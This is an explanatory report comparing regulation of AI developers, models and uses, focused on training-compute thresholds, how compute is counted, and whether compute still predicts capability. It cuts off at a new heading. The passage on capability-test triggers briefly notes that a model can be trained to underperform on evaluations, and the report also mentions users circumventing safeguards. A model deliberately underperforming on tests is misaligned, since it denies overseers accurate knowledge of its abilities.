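# Regulating AI developers, AI models or AI uses: how the three approaches compare

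## What does it mean to regulate developers, models or uses?

Legislators have mostly chosen among three ways to define what a law on artificial intelligence applies to. Entity-based regulation applies to a company because of features such as its revenue or its spending on AI research. Model-based regulation applies because of a feature of a model, the trained neural network at the core of an AI product. That feature is usually the amount of computation used in training, but it can also be the abilities the model shows in tests. Use-based regulation applies because of the purpose or setting in which somebody uses an AI system, such as hiring or credit.

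The choice matters most for general-purpose models, which can write, program, interpret images and operate a computer, and especially for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The frontier has no settled boundary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any general-purpose model or system that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of capability tests. Legislators tend to prefer an easier measure, most often training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as a single multiplication. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models), the class of models with the heaviest duties.

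### Trigger, bearer and duty

Debates about the three approaches often mix together three questions that a legislator can answer separately. The first is what fact makes the law apply, which is the trigger. The second is who must then act. This may be the developer, the organisation that trains a model, or the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. EU law calls the developer a "provider", a word that also covers a firm that builds a finished product on someone else's model. The third question is what they must do, and about which of their activities, which is the duty.

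In banking law, what triggers a rule can be very different from what the rule requires. US law treats a bank as systemically important once it holds $250 billion in assets, an example that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses to explain thresholds. The bank does not have to shrink, but the Federal Reserve scrutinizes it more closely, looking at much more than the size of its balance sheet.

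California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has the same structure. The statute, which the online archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The definition therefore depends on both the model and the company, but the duties largely concern the company. It must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, the security of unreleased models, internal governance, and the risks of its own use of the technology.

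Other combinations are possible. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) suggests using annual spending of more than $1 billion on AI research and development as a trigger, without reference to any model. The paper also discusses a Texas bill, HB 1709, which had a use trigger but would have placed duties on developers and distributors as well as on the businesses using the system. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026) proposes a national register for frontier models, under which commercial buyers would also face penalties if they failed to check that a model was registered. The oldest design in the table below comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to its 2021 draft of the AI Act.

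| Law or proposal | Trigger | Who bears the duty | What the duty covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission draft, 2021 | Intended purpose of a system, such as hiring | The system's provider and its users | That system: data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy |
| Texas HB 1709 (bill, 2025) | Use in decisions on jobs, banking, insurance and similar services | Developers, distributors and deployers | Risk plans and impact assessments for such uses |
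| Hadfield's register | A model at the frontier | Developers and commercial buyers | Disclosure by the developer, a check by the buyer |
| California SB 53, upper tier | A model above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | The developer | The company's safety practices, including internal use |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | More than $1 billion a year in AI research spending | The developer | Left open, but aimed at the company's risky activities as a whole |

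Keeping the columns separate makes objections easier to judge. If training compute turns out to be a poor guide to danger, that objection applies to only one column, and a legislature can change the trigger and keep the rest of the law. New York came close to doing this with its frontier law, the RAISE Act. According to the Center for Data Innovation, amendments in March 2026 replaced a $100 million floor on computing costs, and a clause on models derived from other models, with California's wording. The amendments kept the requirement to have a safety framework.

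Regulation can also target chips, cloud providers and AI agents. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on accepting oversight. An earlier California bill would have put duties on companies that supply computing power. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) traces the many European statutes that already apply to providers of agents.

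### How a frontier model comes about and reaches people

A frontier model begins with pretraining. The developer gathers a huge amount of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet, and feeds it through a neural network. Whenever the network makes a mistake, a training algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but still needs refining.

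Further training refines the base model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards answers that people prefer, or mathematics and code that pass a program's checks. Since early 2025, a growing share of progress has come from this later training and from inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it answers or acts. The same model often does better on a hard problem when it has more inference compute.

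A developer does not have to release the model straight away. Its staff may use the model for months to write software or run experiments, and outsiders know least about this stage, called internal deployment. At some point the developer combines the model with other software into a system. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. An AI agent is a system whose added software lets the model plan, use tools and act with little supervision.

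A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let others use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. Or it can publish the weights, making the model an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and change.

Other organisations then adapt the models they receive. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, for instance on a hospital's radiology images, and usually takes far less compute than the original training run. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it gains much of the stronger model's ability. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Finally, deployers such as banks, hospitals and public offices use the systems on actual cases.

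Each approach starts to apply at a different point along this path, mainly because the quantities that trigger the rules become measurable at different times. *The California Report* uses "determination time" for the moment when anyone can first measure the quantity that a law depends on. A company's spending and revenue appear in its accounts before a training run starts. The developer can also estimate training compute in advance, since it has to budget for it. Test results for dangerous abilities exist only once there is a model to test, and the number of people who depend on a model becomes known only after release. A late trigger limits the duties that a law can sensibly impose. For example, it is hard to require a developer to select training data carefully if it learns only a year after training that the law applies to it.

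### One model under three kinds of law

A hypothetical company, Alder, has $3 billion in annual revenue and spends well over $1 billion a year on AI research. In January it starts training a model, planning to use 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Training ends in April, and Alder's engineers use the model inside the company from May to August. In September Alder releases it through an API, and the following February a bank builds it into a tool that ranks job applicants.

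An entity-based law with a $1 billion spending trigger covers Alder before training begins, because of what Alder spent the year before. The law's duties can extend to anything risky Alder does from then on, including how it vets staff, how it guards its research secrets and what its engineers let the model do between May and August. The law doesn't cover the bank, which spends nothing comparable on developing AI.

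A model-based law can also apply to Alder early, depending on how it is drafted. SB 53 counts a company as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of a model above the compute threshold, which Alder does in January. But some duties begin later. Alder must publish a report on the model when it deploys it, and SB 53 defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. Alder therefore doesn't have to publish this report during its four months of internal use, and a law whose only duties arose at release would require nothing from it until September. California narrows this gap with a duty on the company. A large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself. On the three-month schedule, Alder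 would probably send one summary before the public release. The bank again has no duties, since it has trained no frontier model.

The Commission's 2021 draft reverses the order. It requires nothing in the first thirteen months. The bank's tool then falls into the high-risk class because its purpose is to help decide who gets a job. Because the bank built the tool, it must show that the tool meets the requirements on data, documentation and human oversight before it goes into service. The bank also takes on the duties of a user once its personnel department starts ranking applicants. Alder would probably have no duties, because it sold a general-purpose model with no stated purpose in hiring, though the Texas bill might have imposed some on it as a developer.

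The approaches also cover different harms. If the tool ranks women below equally qualified men, SB 53 does not help the applicants, because its definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. If the model instead helps an Alder employee prepare a cyberattack in June, a law on hiring tools does not cover the attack, and that law first applies eight months later anyway.

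### From uses to models to companies

Regulation began with uses because early machine learning systems were built for specific ones. Hadfield recalls that before late 2022 most systems did one narrow job, such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones or predicting which borrowers would repay. Each was used by an organisation, such as a bank or a hospital, that the state already knew how to find. The Commission's draft of April 2021 suited such systems. It took its method from product safety law and sorted systems by intended purpose. It banned a few practices, allowed high-risk systems subject to requirements and checks, and left most of the rest with light transparency duties or none. The Commission had also examined mandatory requirements for every AI system regardless of risk, but preferred the narrower scheme because it kept compliance costs down.

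After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it became harder to base regulation on an AI system's intended purpose, because a model that drafts letters, writes code and answers chemistry questions has no single purpose to classify. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gave the fullest early statement of this problem. It had 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, academics and policy researchers. The paper argued that rules for sensitive sectors, though useful, would miss some of the gravest risks, and gave three reasons.

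Dangerous abilities can appear without warning. Overall performance improves fairly smoothly as models grow, but particular skills have sometimes jumped, and users keep finding new ones after release through better prompts, fine-tuning or added tools. Safeguards on a released model are also unreliable, because people who want to misuse it keep looking for ways around them. Abilities can also spread through copying and imitation. When Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, copies were on public websites within a week. A Stanford team then fine-tuned LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT, for less than $600. A regulator who oversees only hospitals, banks and power stations will miss a criminal who downloads such a model. "Frontier AI Regulation" concluded that rules must apply during development, at release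 and afterwards. It suggested using very large training runs, perhaps those above 10^26 FLOP, as a rough first test of which models to regulate.

Parts of this were conjecture in 2023. Researchers disagreed about whether the jumps in ability were real or came from how they were measured, and Anderljung and colleagues thought that the models then in use did not yet pose severe risks to public safety. Later events have supported their central worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find, on its own, thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems. Neither ability depends on a model's sector or stated purpose. CSIS's *Toward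 a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier laws by a Washington think tank, credits the Mythos episode with reviving the White House's interest in reviewing models before release.

Proposals to regulate by company size came last, partly because of dissatisfaction with compute thresholds. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a model trigger, and commissioned an expert report, which was published in June 2025. Its working group advised against relying on training compute alone, but was equally wary of ordinary measures of company size such as headcount, which would miss small but influential developers like China's DeepSeek and cover big firms in other industries that were only trying AI out. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger, published a month later, avoids the second problem by counting only spending on developing advanced AI. SB 53,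 which became California law that September, kept the compute threshold and added one for revenue. Under the law, any developer of a frontier model must publish basic facts about it on release, such as its intended uses and the restrictions on them, but only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

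## Why regulate models by training compute, and how is it counted?

Most laws and bills on frontier models use training compute as a trigger, either alone or with a second condition. A developer can get a good estimate of a language model's training compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, without counting each operation. It usually settles both numbers before training begins.

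### A rule of thumb and two models

The usual formula is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the weights and any other numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model processes in training. The six goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this takes about four more. The formula leaves out some calculations that grow with the length of text the model reads at once, but in large models these are usually a small share.

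Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a dense model, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The figure is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well under half of California's 10^26.

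DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of its network consists of separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. The idle ones perform no operations, so the convention, which *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, also follows, is to use the active parameters as N. With 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives:

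6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was therefore about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, even though DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well as leading closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the EU's threshold.

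This total can also be checked from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they reached. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining. To reach 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. That is roughly 35% of the top speed given for Nvidia's H100, a close relative of DeepSeek's H800 chips, in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers of general-purpose models. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples, so DeepSeek's numbers look believable. A regulator or cloud provider could use the same check to catch a developer that understated its compute tenfold, though probably not one that understated it by a fifth.

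### What counts as training

The formula works well for pretraining, but it is less clear how to treat the steps before and after it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the fullest defence of compute as a regulatory trigger, Heim and Koessler (2024) would count only pretraining. Fine-tuning at the time usually added about 1% to the total, and many organisations fine-tune the same model, so recounting each time would burden many of them and provide little information.

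The EU chose a wider measure, "cumulative" compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer should count everything that contributes to the model's abilities before release, including fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data (training text that another model writes). If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and training a stronger model that it then distils into the new one. The last exclusion is large. For example, DeepSeek transferred some reasoning ability from its R1 series to V3, but the compute that trained R1 would not count towards V3 under these rules. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* criticises regulatory frameworks for often leaving out distillation and similar methods.

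Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases. A training run may crash and restart from a saved copy, so the developer repeats some of the work. A future model might keep learning after release, making it unclear when training ends. Or a model above the threshold might design a much more efficient successor that stays below it. They accept that each question has an answer, but they expect states to answer differently and developers near a threshold to prefer whichever answer keeps them under it.

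The Commission accepts an error of 30% either way, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might really have used slightly more than 10^25. Heim and Koessler think the details of how compute is counted are not critical, because the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, 30% is a little over two months of growth. Their argument works well for developers that are scaling up quickly, since they will soon exceed any fixed threshold anyway, but it is weaker for a developer that deliberately stays just below the threshold.

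### The case for a first filter

The main argument for using compute is that models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, falls smoothly as compute rises. Their fitted curve implies that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, if the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more data. Lower loss has tended to bring better performance on practical tasks.

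Another advantage is that developers can estimate compute before training, so a law can require them to protect the weights while training is still under way. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pretraining. The study shares its main title and one author with the earlier paper.

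Compute is also hard to hide or avoid. A developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, but it can lower a model's test score without making the model much less capable. Cloud companies can see how much compute a customer uses without seeing its code or data. A high threshold also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, excluding salaries and experiments.

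They acknowledge that compute is only a rough guide to a model's loss, as loss is to ability and ability is to risk. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. They therefore want to use compute only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should trigger notification, testing and a risk assessment, and the results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration before it does a full ecological assessment. A few precautions, such as securing the weights, can start at the compute threshold if the developer may drop them once tests show little danger. They think most rules on AI, including those on discrimination and copyright, should not depend on compute.

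The more serious mistake under this design is to miss a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, because the filter never sends it for testing. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer only pays for some unnecessary tests. Erben and colleagues, writing after the link between pretraining compute and ability had weakened, would use the threshold more modestly, to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models of the moment rather than to track a fixed level of ability.

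### How the United States arrived at 10^26

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made 10^26 FLOP the standard American threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the order contained two definitions. The first was broad and based on ability. It covered models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The second was the compute threshold, a placeholder until the Department of Commerce could write a better definition. Companies had to tell the government about models above the threshold that they were training or planning, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

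The drafters set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, above the training compute of existing models. The most capable ones had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model over the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found 10^26 to be the point at which models become dangerous. They make a good case, but the threshold was only meant to cover the next generation of models, whose abilities were still unknown. The order is no longer in force.

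California's SB 1047 adopted the same threshold in 2024 and attached heavier duties to it. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and the attorney general could have sued them for damages. The threshold test changed as the bill moved through the legislature. The version the state senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP *or* if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second condition was a way to cover efficient models that stayed under the compute threshold. The final version dropped that condition and required more than 10^26 FLOP *and* a computing cost above $100 million, with a separate rule for modified models. The cost requirement excluded models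 that exceeded the compute threshold but were cheap to train.

It is unclear whether the $100 million floor would have exempted any models at first. The *Legal Considerations* paper assumes that a training run of 10^26 FLOP already cost more than that, in which case the floor would have exempted none. Heim and Koessler estimate that such a run cost $70 million, in which case the floor would have exempted models trained with up to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. At the price and efficiency that DeepSeek reports for V3, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $160 million. In any case, the floor would have mattered more each year, because the computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips had been doubling about every two years. A state agency could have revised the compute threshold from 2027, but changing the $100 million floor would have required a new law.

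In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system is used, for example whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, so it would apply strict standards to even simple uses of a large model.

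These objections call for different laws. To address the worry about small models, a legislature needs a broader test for which models the law covers, while the complaint about settings is a reason to regulate uses. The clause that the legislature removed after May would have covered some smaller models, though probably not a narrow one that does badly on general tests. The executive order had set a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for one narrow group, models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Heim and Koessler were unsure that this made sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, so many more laboratories could cross a threshold low enough to cover them, and there was little research on whether compute predicts their abilities. Heim and Koessler agree that harms such as biased hiring need rules on applications.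 They would add those rules to a compute filter, whereas Newsom treated the lack of such rules as a reason to reject the filter.

### Other features of a model that could trigger a law

A legislature could regulate models by features other than compute. Heim and Koessler compared eleven features and rated compute as middling for how well it tracks risk, below capability tests. They rated it above those tests for ease of measurement and resistance to manipulation. The table compares compute with four alternatives.

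| Trigger | Who can measure it | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer; cloud providers can check | Estimate before training, final figure after it | A rough guide to risk |
| Tested dangerous capabilities | The developer, or outside experts with enough access | During training at the earliest | A failed test does not prove that the ability is absent |
| Benchmark index | Anyone able to run the tests on the model | Once there is a model to test | Tests become outdated, and developers can game them |
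| Training cost | The developer, from its budget and market prices | Estimate before training | The same compute gets cheaper every year |
| Number of users | The company that offers the model | After release | Misses theft and internal use |

Alder, the hypothetical company in the previous section, would know its compute and cost in January. It could test for dangerous capabilities by April at the latest, but a trigger based on users could not apply before September.

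Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are attractive because outsiders can often run them. An index that combines several benchmarks would catch a model that does a lot with little compute, as the May version of SB 1047 was meant to do. But that version compared models with the performance of a 2024 model, and more and more ordinary models would have exceeded that level as the field improved.

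A threshold based on user numbers suits harms that grow as more people use a model. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops that two Washington think tanks held in 2023, mention the EU's special rules for very large online platforms as a precedent. Such a threshold would not cover a model with ten users, one of whom is building a weapon, so it works better alongside a compute threshold than as a replacement for one.

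The Institute for Law & AI's paper raises the more unusual option of regulating models because they are unfamiliar. US law treats chemicals this way, counting a substance as new and requiring approval if it is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list. Models would leave the frontier category once regulators understood them. It is difficult to decide when a model is understood, and a regulator would probably need compute or something similar to make a first guess.

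Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators worry about, but they also face the most serious objection. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a law applies only once a model proves dangerous, developers have "perverse incentives" not to investigate. If they didn't, the law could miss dangerous models, and the public would also learn less about the risks, because it depends on developers for most of what it knows about them.

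A law can weaken that incentive in several ways. In Heim and Koessler's two-step scheme, training compute triggers the duty to test, so a developer cannot escape the duty by staying ignorant. A law can also base duties on what a developer should have expected, as the May version of SB 1047 did with the phrase "could reasonably be expected", although a court might have to decide what was reasonable. Or someone other than the developer can do the testing, and the AI Act gives the European Commission power to evaluate models itself. The two-step scheme removes the reward for not testing at all, but none of these measures entirely solves the problem, because a developer that has to test can still test badly, and a model can be trained to underperform.

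Compute thresholds encourage evasion too. Toner and Fist compare them to the US rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which has led people to split large payments into smaller ones. A developer could likewise look for creative ways to count its compute. That would weaken oversight, but the developer would still have a reason to find out what its model can do. A badly designed capability trigger would remove that reason.

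## Does training compute still track what a model can do?

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) published data on how the company's models had improved. His colleague Sam McCandlish gave the compute figure on social media the same day, adding that many of the models had used considerably less. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that outsiders had assumed much more. Kaplan and McCandlish are also the first two names on the 2020 paper that showed how smoothly a language model's loss falls as compute rises.

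*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. But "most" allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, suspects that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26.

Under California's SB 53, one model above the training compute threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, so it would have to publish a safety framework even if its other models fell below the threshold. But the duty to publish a report at release applies to each model separately, so a Claude model below the threshold doesn't need one, however capable it is.

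Other developers seem to use far more compute. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, repeats a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic itself said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that later ones would be "much bigger", according to a note that Willison (2025) reproduced. Kaplan now thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure.

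### Better algorithms

With better algorithms, a developer can reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. Kaplan thinks such progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, the time it takes for the compute requirement to fall by a factor of ten is

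log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years

or about 15 months. A model that took 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2026 would take 10^25 by the spring of 2027.

The estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports earlier estimates ranging from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, so a tenfold saving could take from 17 months to almost four years. President Biden's executive order set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, a little over three years before Anthropic's disclosure. Even if efficiency grew by only 1.8 times a year, 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 could achieve what took about 6 × 10^26 in October 2023. At sixfold a year, the equivalent is about 2.6 × 10^28.

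If this were the only change, a legislature could deal with it by lowering the threshold on a schedule. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff make this point in a critique of compute-based policies, but they argue that a bigger problem is developers' use of new methods to improve their models, because nobody understands well how much those methods gain from more compute.

### Reinforcement learning, distillation and synthetic data

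When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of a model's training compute. Reinforcement learning has since become much more important, and it can make a model much more capable with relatively little compute. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning does not explain the whole gain, because o1 also used more inference compute, and OpenAI may not have built o1 on GPT-4o.

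DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer example because its base model, DeepSeek-V3, is known. R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the total was about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of the EU's threshold.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

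Developers have been quickly increasing the compute they use for reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI in 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. Reinforcement learning would then make up more of the compute counted towards a threshold on total training compute. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more ability than one used for pretraining, so two models with the same total can differ widely in ability.

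Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so much of the relevant compute goes into the other model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model it learned from, with 3% of the compute. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models partly on the outputs of a much larger one, Behemoth. A full count of a distilled model's compute would also include the compute used to train the larger model and generate its outputs.

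The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, whereas the Biden order did not. Microsoft used GPT-4o to write training text for its phi-4 model, and Epoch AI estimates that this took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model. Developers also train reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers credited such graders with helping their system reach gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, yet Epoch AI finds that regulators' counts leave out the compute that goes into these graders.

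### Inference compute

In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how inference compute affects AI agents' performance. Evaluators usually stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens. AISI instead raised the limit step by step on tasks in cybersecurity, programming, mathematics, academic subjects and health care, and recorded how success changed.

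On AISI's suite of narrow cybersecurity tasks, agents solved about 8% of tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved results on programming tasks by about 25%. AISI also ran models on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

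AISI then estimated how long a cybersecurity task can be, in human working time, before an agent's chance of success falls below 80%. For the most capable models, this length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program.

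Adding inference compute to the training total would not solve the problem, because the amounts are so different. Running a trained model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, 30 million tokens come to

2 × (37 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^6) ≈ 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP

This is around a millionth of the compute DeepSeek used to train the model. The added compute can decide whether an attack succeeds, yet it is too small to noticeably change the total. The person running the agent also chooses the budget, usually long after the developer has finished counting training compute. Tools can also make a model more capable without extra training. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, makes a Claude model much better at software work by connecting it to files, databases and other programs.

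### What is hard to count

The European Commission lets developers leave failed experiments out of a model's training compute, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure what went into that model. But developers find better algorithms through experiments. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, at the $70 million to $160 million estimated earlier, would cost less than 2% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest presumably went on serving customers, but it also includes the research that made the models efficient, which is not counted toward any single-model threshold.

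The compute used to make synthetic data is hard to count even where the rules include it. A model with 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP of other training would cross the EU's threshold if its developer used another 25% to generate text for it, and that compute is easy to add up. But the developer of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used models to build practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes, and other developers have models filter or rewrite existing data. It is unclear how much of that work should count toward the total, or toward which model's total if several learn from the same material.

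If models keep learning after release, their total training compute will keep growing. Suppose a developer releases a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and keeps training it on users' work, at 2 × 10^24 FLOP a month. It crosses California's threshold after five months, when thousands of companies may already depend on it. A law that counts only training before release would never cover this model, while a law that also counts later training would require someone to keep a running total. A milder version of this may already be common. Nesov thinks that both OpenAI and Anthropic continue to pretrain existing models between releases, which makes it harder to say where one model ends and the next begins.

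Training compute thresholds can also miss teams of small models. If a company trains eight specialised models with 2 × 10^25 FLOP each and has them work together, their combined training compute is 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, but no single model crosses a 10^26 threshold. Running a thousand copies of one model adds no training compute, even though many attempts at a task raise the chance that one succeeds. A legislature could add up the training compute of every model in a system, but that would also cover ordinary software that calls several models.

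*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) avoids some of these problems by classifying a company's compute by purpose. The proposal would limit compute used to make AI more capable, while leaving room for safety research and outside access. In doubtful cases, it would count too much compute rather than too little. Auditors would no longer have to assign each operation to a model, but they would have to judge the purpose of research, and companies would have an incentive to relabel it.

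### A fixed threshold can also cover too many models

A fixed threshold also covers more models each year as developers build larger data centres. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast how many notable models would exceed 10^26 operations of training compute. It projected the largest training run of each year from investment in chips, the chips' performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that the training compute of other notable models would be distributed below that of the largest much as it had been since 2010. The median forecast was 10 models above the threshold by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The figure for 2027 could be as low as 10 or as high as 80, depending mainly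 on investment and on how many companies keep up with the leader.

The forecast is hard to check against the actual number in late 2026 because frontier developers publish less about their training than they used to. Any count has to rely on outside estimates, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that these have been too high for Claude, so the true number may be nearer the lower end of the forecast. A low number would mean less work for a regulator, but it wouldn't show that the threshold works, since the number could be low because capable models are staying below the threshold.

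A fixed threshold can cover too many models and too few at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. California's threshold covers Grok 3 but not most of the Claude models released in 2026. The EU's threshold still covers Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024.

### Pretraining loss as a substitute

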